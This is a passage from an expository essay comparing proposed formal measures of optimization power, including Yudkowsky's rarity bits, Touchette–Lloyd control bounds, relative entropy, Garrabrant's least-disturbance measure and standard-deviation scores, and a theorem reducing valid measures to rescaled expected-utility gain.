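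This amounts to comparing the flip only with the certain plans, weighted by p, as in the first row of the last table. With so few plans to compare against, gambles of different value often tie. When utilities run from 0 to 7, the flip and a certain X6 both score 2 bits. They also tie when X6 is worth ten trillion minus one, although X6 is then almost twice as good as the flip.

A more serious fault is that the measure compares an average with individual results. Suppose again that X7 is worth ten trillion, the other utilities run from 0 to 6, and the process does nothing. The achieved distribution is the same as the reference distribution, with an expected utility of about 1.25 trillion. Only X7 is at least that good, so the process scores 3 bits, the same as one that always reaches X7. On the list of 36 plans, a prospect with this expected utility scores 2.17 bits and a certain X7 scores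 5.17. The plan-level measure therefore distinguishes the two, but it also gives a positive score to a process that has changed nothing.

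## Comparing the whole distribution of final states with the reference

Comparing the achieved distribution q directly with the reference distribution p gives a score of zero to a process that changes nothing, since q then equals p. This is an immediate advantage over a list of plans. The approach treats the distribution as the thing a process optimizes and the final state as one draw from it, so both the flip between X4 and X7 and a guaranteed X6 can have a score.

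### Small targets and probable targets

The simplest version of this idea is that optimization makes the final state more predictable. It came up in a 2022 discussion of Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting states, even if something disturbs it along the way.

Four researchers trying to connect this definition with expected utility doubted that the target had to be small. They argued that probability is the most natural measure of size, and a target that a system is steering toward should be probable, which makes it large by that measure.

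A commenter suggested using the entropy of the final distribution instead. The stronger the optimizer, the less an observer learns from seeing the exact final state. The researchers agreed that this was natural but thought it didn't solve the puzzle, because entropy also depends on the description of the state space. This is clearest for continuous quantities. If a position is spread evenly over half a metre, its differential entropy (the standard continuous version of entropy) is −1 bit when the unit is the metre and 5.6 bits when the unit is the centimetre. Relative entropy doesn't change with the unit, but it requires a second distribution to compare with.

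Another commenter proposed measuring the target's size by its probability without the agent. The target is then small under the reference distribution p and large under q. For example, if a process always reaches X7, then X7 has a probability of 1/8 under p and 1 under q. The researchers replied that it can be hard to say what the distribution would be without the agent, but the proposal does remove the apparent contradiction. It also means that a score needs p, not just the entropy of q.

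### A limit on how far observation can reduce entropy

If optimization lowers entropy, how much does a process have to know in order to lower it? Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, answered this in 2000 for controllers, which act on a system to steer its state. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, as a hand brake does. A closed-loop controller observes the system and chooses its action accordingly. The result is an inequality:

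ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here X is the system's state before the controller acts, and C is the action it takes. ΔH_closed is the entropy of the state before the action minus the entropy afterwards. ΔH_open is the largest reduction that an open-loop controller, which acts without observing the state, could achieve with the same actions, starting from any distribution of states. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action, the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for an open-loop controller. So a controller can remove at most one extra bit of entropy, compared with the best open-loop controller, for each bit of information it uses.

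Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a short proof. When a closed-loop controller takes a particular action, it does the same thing as an open-loop controller that always takes that action, except that it starts from a narrower distribution of states. It therefore can't remove more entropy than ΔH_open. Averaging over the actions gives a lower limit on the entropy that remains when the action is known. The final state is at least as uncertain when the action isn't known, so the same limit applies to its total entropy.

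Their simplest example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy if the controller hasn't observed the bit. If it observes the bit and flips it only when it is 1, the result is always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller has 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

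The blind term has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose a computer holds one of 32 strings and a controller guesses which. A correct guess turns the string into all zeros, and a wrong guess turns it into a random string other than all zeros. If the computer starts with one of two equally likely strings, a controller that can see which one it is removes 1 bit of entropy, using 1 bit of information. The best blind guess from this start is wrong half the time and raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. If we used that figure for the blind term, the inequality would wrongly limit the observing controller's entropy reduction to −1.5 bits. The correct blind term is zero, because a blind controller can keep the entropy at zero when the string is certain from the start.

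The limit can be far from what a controller achieves. Suppose instead that a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged and that all 32 strings are equally likely at the start. A controller that sees four of the five binary digits and guesses that the last is 1 lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. Blind guessing can lower the entropy by at most 1 bit, whatever the starting distribution, so we can infer only that the controller used at least 1.17 bits of information, although it used four.

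The larger problem for a measure of optimization is that the bound ignores which state becomes certain. In the single-bit example, a sensor that is always wrong provides as much information as a perfect one, but it makes the controller always produce 1 instead of 0. Touchette and Lloyd count this controller as optimal because it removes the full bit, even though it always fails if the aim was to produce 0. They acknowledged in their earlier paper that control requires more than limiting entropy, but argued that a controller must at least be able to do that. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which applies related ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall, notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to general convex cost functions.

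An agent can also achieve its goal almost always and still reduce entropy less than a blind policy that always fails. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and the agent has to go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one otherwise. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the entropy of success or failure is 0.08 bits. Staying at home guarantees failure, which leaves no entropy. The agent has therefore not reduced entropy more than the best blind policy, and the bound provides no evidence that it looked at the weather.

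A proof published online in 2026 replaces entropy with relative entropy from a goal distribution, so staying at home no longer scores well. With this measure, an agent can get closer to the goal than the best blind policy by at most the agent's mutual information with the environment plus a correction term.

Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work as well. Suppose a lock opens for one of 32 passwords. A blind policy that always enters the same password achieves the greatest possible gain if that password is correct. The blind term covers every starting distribution, including this one, so it is already as large as any possible gain and the information term adds nothing. The difference arises because expected utility is linear in mixtures and entropy is not. One researcher who tried to prove a version for utility got stuck here. He expected information to help when the starting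 distribution is fixed, but found no general way to express how much.

### Relative entropy as a score

Relative entropy uses both distributions. As a score for q, it is:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × log₂ (q(x) / p(x))

When p is uniform, this equals the reduction in entropy from p to q, so in the eight-state case, any final state that is certain to occur scores 3 bits.

Entropy reduction and relative entropy differ when p is uneven. Suppose X0 would occur 99% of the time without the process and X7 the other 1%, and the process swaps these probabilities. The entropy is 0.08 bits before and after, so entropy reduction is zero. Relative entropy is 6.5 bits, which better reflects how much the process has changed the distribution.

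*Do-Divergence* gives a limit on relative entropy similar to Touchette and Lloyd's. Its reference is the distribution that would result if an agent took each action as often as it actually does, but independently of its observations. The relative entropy of the actual distribution from this reference can't exceed the mutual information between actions and observations. For example, Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that opens and closes a door between two halves of a gas container until all the molecules are on one side. If the demon moved the door without using its observations, each molecule would be equally likely to be on either side. Putting n molecules on the chosen side therefore gives a relative entropy of about n bits, so the demon's actions must share at least that much information with its observations. It can get enough information by watching only a small region near the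 door.

However, relative entropy doesn't depend on how the states are ranked, so the demon would get the same score for moving all the molecules to the wrong side, and a guaranteed X0 scores as much as a guaranteed X7. With an uneven reference, the worst state can even score higher than the best. If X7 would occur half the time anyway and the other seven states share the remaining probability equally, a guaranteed X7 scores 1 bit and a guaranteed X0 scores 3.8 bits.

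Relative entropy can also increase when the final state becomes more certain but no better according to the preferences. Suppose a process reaches X6 or X7 with equal chance. Its relative entropy is 2 bits, the same as the optimization power of X6. If the process always reaches X6 instead, its relative entropy rises to 3 bits, even though it never reaches the better state, X7. Three proposals bring the preferences back into the comparison.

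### Turning utility into a code

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, connects utility with description length. An efficient code uses short descriptions for common things and long ones for rare things, as Morse code does when it represents the letter E with a single dot. If M is the distribution for which a code is designed, the ideal description of state x takes log₂ (1/M(x)) bits. Wentworth chooses M so that better states have shorter descriptions:

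M(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

The sum covers all the states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With utilities from 0 to 7, X7 takes about 1 bit to describe, X6 takes about 2, and X0 takes about 8. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. The average description length under q is therefore a constant minus q's expected utility, so minimizing the average length is the same as maximizing expected utility. In Wentworth's example, the code is designed for houses, so turning piles of lumber into a house makes the world shorter to describe.

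The average description length is the cross-entropy of q with M, so it equals the entropy of q plus the relative entropy of q from M. Wentworth interprets maximizing utility as reducing entropy while making the world look like the model M. If something fixes the entropy, as the laws of thermodynamics might, only the relative entropy is left to reduce.

The two parts can conflict. A process that matches M exactly has zero relative entropy from M, but its expected utility is only 6.03, because M gives some probability to every state. A process that reaches X7 with certainty has a relative entropy from M of about 1 bit and a utility of 7. So making the world look like M fully describes the goal only when the entropy is fixed.

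This construction ranks gambles correctly, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that its bits are just units of utility. Getting X7 for certain shortens the average description by 3.5 bits compared with the reference distribution, and its expected utility is 3.5 units above the reference. If we double all the utilities, the preferences don't change, but the saving becomes 7 bits. Wentworth had already noted that each utility function leads to a family of distributions, one for every positive multiplier. This isn't a problem for reinterpreting expected utility, but it makes the size of the score arbitrary.

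The same problem affects a defence of the construction. A critic imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and someone who likes three quarters of them equally. Describing one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so the person can be completely satisfied with almost no compression. The defence was that the small number is correct, because the target is easy to hit, and that compression gives the size of a change a meaning that utility lacks. But the saving of 0.42 bits comes from counting states, as in Yudkowsky's definition. Wentworth's code saves an average of 0.25 bits if the liked states have a utility of 1 and the others 0, and 0.5 bits if the liked states have a utility of 2.

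A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that a system's behaviour might determine the scale. Real systems may not always pick the best option, but may pick better options more often, with probabilities that follow a formula like the one for M. The multiplier would then describe how large a difference in utility has to be before the system reliably responds to it. The commenter was asked in reply where this multiplier would come from. If we estimated it from a system's choices, the bits would have a definite size, but two systems with the same preferences and results could get different scores because one chooses less consistently.

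### Subtracting a score for q itself

Gietelink Oldenziel proposed another repair in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, using only an ordering of the states. By analogy with relative entropy, he started with average optimization power and subtracted the same average computed with q as its own reference. Writing T_p(x) and T_q(x) for the probability of a state at least as good as x under each distribution, the score is:

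Σ q(x) × log₂ (1 / T_p(x)) − Σ q(x) × log₂ (1 / T_q(x))

In the eight-state case, the subtraction reduces the score of a process that does nothing from 1.09 bits to zero. Plain averaging gives this process a positive score because some of the states it leaves to chance are good. If the process is certain to reach one state, the second average is zero, so the score is the same as in Yudkowsky's definition.

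| Prospect | Average with p as reference (bits) | Average with q as reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain X7 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Certain X6 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Flip between X4 and X7 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| No change from p | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Certain X0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip between X0 and X1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

Ending in X0 with certainty no longer scores as high as ending in X7 with certainty, but it still scores the same as doing nothing. The last row shows a worse problem. A coin flip between X0 and X1 scores lower than a certain X0, even though it is better under every utility function that fits the ordering.

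This can also happen near the top of the ordering. Suppose a process that always reaches X6 improves so that it reaches X7 10% of the time and X6 otherwise. Average optimization power rises from 2 bits to 2.1, but the amount subtracted for unpredictability rises from zero to 0.33, so the score falls to 1.77. As we saw earlier, plain averaging gets such comparisons right, so subtracting loses one of the main advantages of averaging. Armstrong's objection still applies, because the score doesn't change when X7 becomes worth ten trillion.

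### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematical foundations of agents, suggested a measure that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel described in 2023. It uses relative entropy to measure disturbance, which is how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would produce an expected utility at least as high as q's. If q involves more disturbance than that, the excess doesn't count.

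Their version measures disturbance by the relative entropy of p from the alternative distribution r. The positive part of the score is:

OP⁺ = the minimum of D(p‖r) over all r with EU(r) ≥ EU(q)

If q is no better than p, then r can be p itself and the positive part is zero. A separate negative part covers processes that lower expected utility. It is the least disturbance that would bring the world from q back to somewhere at least as good as p:

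OP⁻ = the minimum of D(q‖r) over all r with EU(r) ≥ EU(p)

The full score is OP⁺ − OP⁻, and at least one of the two parts is always zero.

The negative part applies, for example, when the final state is certain to be X0. With utilities running from 0 to 7, the reference distribution has an expected utility of 3.5. The smallest change that restores this level is to give X0 and X7 a probability of one half each. The relative entropy of the certain outcome from that mixture is 1 bit, so the score is −1 bit.

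MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel intended this for accidental damage. For deliberate harm, they suggested measuring the smallest disturbance to p that would make things that much worse. If X0 were certain, the score would then be minus infinity. Choosing between these negative parts therefore requires judging what the process was for, which can't be determined from p, q and the utility function.

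Garrabrant's measure always gives a higher score to a gamble with higher expected utility. The score depends on the size of utility differences, but rescaling all the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change it. The next table applies the measure to Armstrong's example.

| Utilities | Score of a certain X6 (bits) | Score of the flip between X4 and X7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
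| X7 raised to ten trillion | −0.19 | 0.46 |
| X6 also raised, to ten trillion minus one | 31.9 | 0.19 |

The measure scores the right option higher in every row. In the second row, X6 has a negative score because the reference distribution includes a one-in-eight chance of ten trillion, and a process that always produces X6 has no such chance. With Yudkowsky's measure, the same process scores 2 bits.

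The 31.9 bits in the last row point to a problem near the maximum expected utility. When the utilities run from 0 to 7, the expected utility can be 7 only if X7 is certain. The minimum must then use a distribution that gives zero probability to seven states that p allows, so the relative entropy of p from it is infinite. If X6 is certain, the score is still finite, because other distributions with the same expected utility give every state some probability.

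An example with two equally likely states, one good and one bad, shows how the score approaches infinity. A process that reaches the good state 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits. At 99% it scores 2.33 bits, and at 99.9% it scores 3.98. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 1.7 bits, with no upper limit. A process that makes the good state certain scores infinity even if that state would have occurred 99% of the time anyway and the process removed only the last 1% of risk.

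Reversing the order of the distributions in the positive part, so that the measure uses D(r‖p), would avoid this. A process certain to end in X7 would then score 3 bits, as in Yudkowsky's definition, and one certain to end in X6 would score about 1 bit. The reversed version becomes infinite when a process makes a state possible that p rules out and no other distribution would be as good. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel noted that relative entropy is only one possible notion of disturbance, so the infinite score is an objection to their version and not to Garrabrant's general idea.

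Changing the order wouldn't make the measure linear in mixtures. In the original version, a final state certain to be X4 scores 0.03 bits and one certain to be X6 scores 1.07. A coin flip between them scores 0.33, less than their average of 0.55. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compared this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of the information in each outcome. In the extreme case, a coin flip between X4 and X7 scores 0.62 bits before anyone looks, but an observer who scores the known state afterwards has an even chance of getting an infinite score.

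## Measuring the gain in expected utility instead

Expected utility already gives an uncertain prospect a single value, so a measure built on it doesn't require working out how improbable a result is. With utilities from 0 to 7, the flip between X4 and X7 has an expected utility of 5.5 and the reference distribution has 3.5, so the gain is 2 units.

This gain is linear in mixtures, ranks gambles correctly and is zero for a process that changes nothing. Among the earlier proposals, only Wentworth's code has all three properties, because the bits it saves measure the same gain. The size of the gain therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, which is also a fault of Wentworth's bits.

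A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommended a score that is linear in utility instead of one measured in bits. Utilities under the reference distribution can follow any pattern, so there is no reason to expect them to fit a scale of bits.

### Altair's rate of change

In 2012 Altair worked with expected utility, though he later came to prefer a ranking alone. He objected that the tail probability doesn't measure how good or bad the other states are. A process that reaches X6 gets the same 2 bits even if X7, which it missed, is worth far more. It also gets the same 2 bits if X0 is a disaster, although avoiding a disaster seems more impressive.

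He suggested that a process shifts a probability distribution over states instead of selecting one state. Moving probability toward better states should then raise the score, and the score should have the same sign as the change in expected utility. He measured this change at each instant as EU′(t), the rate of change of the expected utility EU(t) at time t.

Altair also wanted a constant positive score to mean that expected utility grows exponentially, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and so earn increasing returns. The rate EU′(t) has the right sign, but if it is constant, expected utility grows only in a straight line. Dividing it by EU(t) gives exponential growth, but a negative expected utility that is falling then gets a positive score. His tentative answer was to divide by the absolute value:

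OP(t) = EU′(t) / |EU(t)|

If expected utility starts at 2 and the score stays at 0.1 per day, expected utility reaches about 5.4 after ten days and 14.8 after twenty.

The problem with the formula is that it depends on where the utility scale has its zero. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) adapts it to compare two distributions by dividing EU(q) − EU(p) by |EU(p)|. With utilities from 0 to 7, a guaranteed X7 scores 3.5/3.5, or 1. If we add 10 to every utility, it scores 0.26, and if we subtract 3, it scores 7. Subtracting 3.5 makes the formula divide by zero. Exponential growth also depends on the zero. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at each step, but adding 10 to each term gives 11, 12, 14, 18, which doesn't grow exponentially.

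Altair knew that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't define a zero point for utility, but he wondered whether there is a natural one. Every optimizer needs resources, such as computer hardware and energy for an AI, so he proposed assigning zero utility to having no resources and therefore being unable to do anything. But utilities describe what an optimizer prefers, not what it can do. Someone might prefer a world in which they have no resources to one in which they have many and everyone suffers, and the second world would then need a negative utility. Altair also found the absolute value ad hoc and was puzzled by the infinite scores near zero.

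One commenter favoured the plain rate of change and disagreed about exponential growth, arguing that utility can grow exponentially only when optimization power also grows, so constant power should produce slower growth. A later forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive, and objected that a shift in the probabilities of different utilities doesn't explain how a process has power.

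### Standard deviations as the unit

A better unit came up in the replies to Altair. One commenter suggested dividing the gain by the average expected utility of the available options, then withdrew the idea because the average can be zero or negative. The commenter's replacement was the standard deviation of the options' expected utilities, which is a measure of their spread. In 2023, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a version that uses the spread of utility under the reference distribution instead:

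OP_SD = (EU(q) − EU(p)) / SD(p, u), where SD(p, u) = √( Σ p(x) [u(x) − EU(p)]² )

Adding a constant to all the utilities changes neither the gain nor the spread, and doubling all the utilities doubles both, so the score stays the same in both cases. In the eight-state case, the spread is 2.29.

The same commenter offered another unit for strong optimizers, which may get close to the best possible result. The unit is the largest gain available, so a process that reaches maximum utility scores 1. This resembles regret, a standard measure of how far a strategy's payoff falls short of the best possible payoff. A commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* recommended using regret. The score here is 1 minus the share of the available gain that the process failed to obtain.

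| Prospect | Gain in expected utility | Gain in standard deviations | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain X7 | 3.5 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| Certain X6 | 2.5 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| Flip between X4 and X7 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| No change from p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain X0 | −3.5 | −1.53 | −1.00 |

Both scores put gambles in the right order. In Armstrong's example, when the utility of X7 is raised to ten trillion, the flip scores 1.13 standard deviations and a certain X6 scores −0.38. If the utility of X6 is then raised almost as high, the flip scores 0.58 and a certain X6 scores 1.73. In the case with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the certain middle state scores 0.39 and the gamble scores −0.20. The gamble's score is negative because the gamble is worse than leaving the world alone.

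An observer also can't expect looking at the result to change the score on average. Once the outcome is certain, X4 scores 0.22 standard deviations and X7 scores 1.53. Their average is 0.87, the same as the flip's score before anyone looks.

If the spread is taken over options, as in the earlier version of the score, expected utility has a standard deviation of 1.71 instead of 2.29 across the 36 plans made up of guaranteed states and coin flips. This raises every score in the table by 34%, so a guaranteed X7 still scores 1.4 times as much as a guaranteed X6. This is an advantage over the rarity scores, whose ratios changed because adding plans raised some scores and lowered others.

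But measuring the gain in standard deviations doesn't always fit Altair's intuitions about good and bad tails. If X0 is worth −1,000, a guaranteed X6 raises expected utility by 127.5 instead of 2.5, yet its score falls from 1.09 to 0.38 because the standard deviation grows by a larger factor than the gain. Measured as a share of the largest possible gain, the same result rises from 0.71 to 0.99, because avoiding X0 now accounts for nearly all of that gain.

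The unit also shrinks when one outcome is nearly certain under the reference distribution. Suppose that without the process, a bad state would occur 99% of the time and a good one 1%. A process that guarantees the good state scores 9.9 standard deviations. If the good state's chance were 1 in 10,000, the score would be about 100, and it grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. If the bad state is certain without the process, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined.

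### The six formal requirements

To examine whether a measure of optimization should depend on expected utility, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties they wanted in a score OP(p, q, u) and worked out which formulas had them all. In the table, r is another distribution that a process might achieve.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in the probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump | OP is continuous in p, q and u |
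| Invariance under scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | A process that leaves expected utility the same scores zero | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if EU(q) = EU(p) |
| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if EU(q) > EU(r) |
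| Linearity in mixtures | A mixture scores the average of its parts | OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

The two invariance requirements are there because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Strict monotonicity and the zero requirement together give the score the sign Altair wanted. Strict monotonicity also rules out a score of 1 for every improvement and −1 for every deterioration, even though such a score would pass his sign test.

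### What the requirements leave

The six requirements allow only one kind of score, the expectation under q of a normalized utility function. Normalizing a utility function means fixing its zero and unit, which the preferences alone do not determine. The zero must be set so that the reference distribution has an expected utility of 0.

The distribution q is a mixture of prospects that each lead to one final state for certain, so by linearity its score must be the average of their scores. If f(x) is the score for reaching x with certainty, then OP = Σ q(x) f(x). The function f can depend on p and u, but not on q.

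Strict monotonicity then implies that f is u with a shift and a positive rescaling. Take a state x between the worst state and the best. For some probability t, a gamble that gives the best state with probability t, and otherwise the worst, has the same expected utility as x. Raising t slightly makes the gamble better than x, so it must score higher than x, and lowering t slightly must make it score lower. The gamble's score is linear in t, so at the original t it must equal the score of x. So f places x the same fraction of the way from worst to best as u does, which average optimization power failed to do in the case with utilities 0, 3 and 4.

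The zero requirement settles the shift. A process that does nothing has q equal to p, so f must average zero under p. This leaves only the unit, s:

OP(p, q, u) = (EU(q) − EU(p)) / s(p, u)

The invariance requirements mean that doubling the utilities must double s and that adding a constant to them must not change s. Continuity means that s can't jump. Conversely, any positive s with these properties gives a score that meets all six requirements.

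The standard deviation has these properties unless all the states possible under p have the same utility, which makes it zero. It doubles when the utilities double, stays the same when a constant is added to all of them, and changes smoothly with p and u. The standard-deviation score is therefore one of the measures the theorem allows, except in the zero case. The largest available gain also works as s, except when the reference distribution already guarantees a best state.

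MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel illustrated the theorem by dividing the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed states. The first state must be better than the second, or the scores come out in reverse order. Dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest utilities avoids this, and gives a score of 0.5 in the eight-state case when X7 is certain.

The theorem also needs one exception that its statement omits. Suppose we shrink all the utilities toward zero. By scaling invariance, the score of getting X7 for certain stays fixed as they shrink. But once the utilities are all zero, every prospect has the same expected utility and must score zero, so the score jumps, which violates continuity. The requirements are therefore consistent only if we exclude utility functions that give every state the same value.

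### The unit is still open

For a given task, s is the same for every process, so all the allowed scores rank processes exactly as expected utility does. A new measure could only add something when we compare different tasks, and those comparisons depend on the choice of s. Suppose one process always reaches X6 in the eight-state case, and another always reaches the better of two equally likely states. Reaching X6 scores higher if we measure the gain in standard deviations (1.09 against 1), but lower if we measure it as a share of the largest possible gain (0.71 against 1). The six requirements give no reason to prefer either result.

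Further requirements could narrow the choice. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising way forward was to consider several acts of optimization in sequence, and mentioned that the scores of successive steps should perhaps add up to the score of the whole. Standard-deviation scores don't add up this way. Moving from the reference distribution to the flip between X4 and X7 scores 0.87, and moving from the flip to a certain X7 scores 1, but going directly to X7 scores 1.53 instead of the sum, 1.87. The steps add up only if s is the same for every reference distribution, as it is when s is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities.

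They also thought it natural to ask for scores that add across independent tasks, as bits of information do, but didn't work out how to get them. If the utility of a joint result is the sum of the utilities in two tasks, none of the allowed scores add in general. They would add only if both tasks had the same s, and doubling the utilities in one task doubles only that task's s.

A seventh requirement, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", is informal. A measure is weird if adding an impossible catastrophe to the list of states can change the score, as happened with the utility-weighted tail. Dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest utilities has this fault, because even an impossible catastrophe can increase that difference. Dividing by the standard deviation avoids it, because impossible states have no weight in the calculation. But if the reference distribution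 p gives one state probability 1, the standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a unit, since any difference in utility would have to involve a state that p rules out.

To be interesting, a measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility functions directly. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered their theorem moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting the other six requirements could do this, though they allowed that a subtle choice of unit might. They introduced the theorem as showing that no measure can meet all seven requirements, but the proof covers only the six formal ones, so it establishes what form a score must take without establishing that the form is useless. They also suggested that there may be nothing further to find, because utility functions already measure optimization directly, whereas probabilities don't directly measure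 information.

### Which requirement each proposal breaks

*Optimisation Measures* checks average optimization power, the utility-weighted tail, Altair's formula and Garrabrant's least disturbance against the six requirements. The next table adds the other proposals, for the case where every state has a nonzero reference probability and the utilities aren't all equal.

| Proposal | Requirements broken |
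|---|---|
| Average optimization power | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Utility-weighted tail | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Rarity on a finite list of plans | Continuity, zero, monotonicity, linearity |
| Rarity among all mixtures | Zero, linearity |
| Relative entropy of q from p | Zero, monotonicity, linearity |
| Average with p minus average with q | Continuity, zero, monotonicity, linearity |
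| Bits saved by Wentworth's code | Scaling |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | Linearity, and monotonicity below the reference |
| Altair's formula | Translation, and continuity where EU(p) is zero |
| Gain in standard deviations | None |
| Share of the largest gain | None |

The entries for Garrabrant and Altair differ slightly from those in *Optimisation Measures*, which finds a single broken requirement for each. Altair's score jumps where it divides by zero. Garrabrant's measure follows expected utility among processes that improve on the reference distribution, but not always among those that make things worse. In the eight-state case, a process that always gives X3 has an expected utility of 3 and scores −0.19 bits. A gamble that gives X0 60% of the time and X7 40% of the time has a lower expected utility, 2.8, but a higher score, −0.03 bits, because a small change in its probabilities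 would bring its expected utility back to 3.5. The alternative negative part for deliberate harm doesn't have this problem, since it depends on q only through q's expected utility.

Any measure other than a rescaled gain in expected utility violates at least one of the requirements. When asked which could be dropped, one of the authors replied that invariance should certainly be kept, while the zero requirement and strict monotonicity might be dropped, but only with an argument about what the measure is for. Another option is to replace linearity with convexity, so that a mixture could score less than the average of its parts but never more. Neither author had explored this option.

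### A difficult feat that pays badly

The strongest challenge to the zero requirement and strict monotonicity came from a commenter on *Optimisation Measures*. In the commenter's example, someone who wants as much income as possible can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter saw no reason to assume that the robbery takes less optimization power, even though strict monotonicity requires it to score lower.

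The reply accepted that measuring how difficult a result is to achieve would be reasonable, but gave a reason to credit only useful optimization. If robbers neither enjoy their work nor make much money from it, their success may not be very impressive, however difficult it was. The reply suggested, as an afterthought, that a desirable result can be a sign that someone had a wide range of options. A difficult result is a poorer sign, because people don't usually aim for difficulty.

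*How to measure optimisation power* gives an example that supports taking a solution's usefulness into account. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. The post argues that we needn't fear such an AI.

Yudkowsky's original definition doesn't reward the robbery either. Suppose that utility is proportional to income and that, without any effort, the person would earn nothing 89% of the time, $500 by robbery 1% of the time, and $2,000 from the job 10% of the time.

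| Measure | Certain robbery | Certain job |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power (bits) | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.49 | 2.99 |
| Relative entropy (bits) | 6.64 | 3.32 |

Optimization power ranks the robbery slightly below the job because it counts every result that pays at least as much as the robbery. Only relative entropy ranks the robbery first, and it would do so even if the robber lost money. None of the three scores reflects skill or effort, so a hard-to-get job and an equally rare lottery win with the same pay would score the same.

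## Whether uncertainty about the final state is counted twice

None of the scores so far increases just because a process's outcome is uncertain. Entropy does, since a system that could be in either of two states has more entropy than one that is certain to be in a particular state. Yudkowsky had compared optimization power to entropy, so in 2012 Armstrong considered whether optimization power should also increase with uncertainty.

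He used the flip between X4 and X7. The two states score 1 bit and 3 bits, which average 2. If optimization power were an entropy, he reasoned, not knowing which state will occur would add another bit, for a total of 3. But a guaranteed X7 also scores 3 bits, and an even chance of X7 or something worse can't be as good. He concluded that mere uncertainty can't increase optimization power.

Adding the entropy of the outcome has even worse consequences than this tie. An even chance of X6 or X7 would score 3.5 bits, more than a guaranteed X7. A process that does nothing leaves all eight states equally likely, so it would score 4.09 bits, the sum of its 1.09-bit average and 3 bits of entropy. The highest possible score, 4.44 bits, would go to a process that reaches X7 only 37% of the time and ends in X0, the worst state, about 5% of the time.

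Armstrong was therefore right to reject the total of 3 bits. But a commenter asked why anyone would add the bit, since the weighted average already seems to represent the uncertainty. Someone else replied with the example of an electron, which has no internal parts and so has zero entropy when its state is known, but 1 bit of entropy when it is equally likely to be in state 4 or state 7.

The reply is correct about entropy, but it doesn't show that optimization power needs the extra bit too.

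### Why the entropy of a mixture needs an extra bit

The extra bit comes from the chain rule for entropy. The book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) illustrates the rule with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone rolls a die, and if it lands tails, they draw a card from a pack of 52. Whether the result is a number or a card reveals how the coin landed, which gives 1 bit. Half the time the die roll adds log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and half the time the card adds log₂ 52, or 5.70 bits. The total entropy is 1 + 1.29 + 2.85 = 5.14 bits.

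In general, suppose a process follows branch i with probability wᵢ, and branch i leads to the final states with probabilities qᵢ. If no two branches can lead to the same state, then:

H(mixture) = H(w) + Σ wᵢ H(qᵢ)

Here H is entropy. The average on the right covers only the uncertainty that remains within each branch after an observer learns which branch occurred, so the formula adds H(w) for the uncertainty about the branch itself. For the electron, no uncertainty remains within either branch, so the whole 1 bit comes from H(w).

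Armstrong's sum has the same form as the chain rule, but it uses optimization powers of 1 and 3 bits in place of the entropies within the branches. The sum would be correct if X4 stood for two equally likely detailed states and X7 for eight. An observer who learned that X4 had occurred would then still lack 1 bit of information, one who learned that X7 had occurred would lack 3, and the total entropy would be 3 bits. But X4 and X7 are each a single final state, so an observer who learns which one occurred has no uncertainty left about the outcome. X7 scores 3 bits because no other state is as good.

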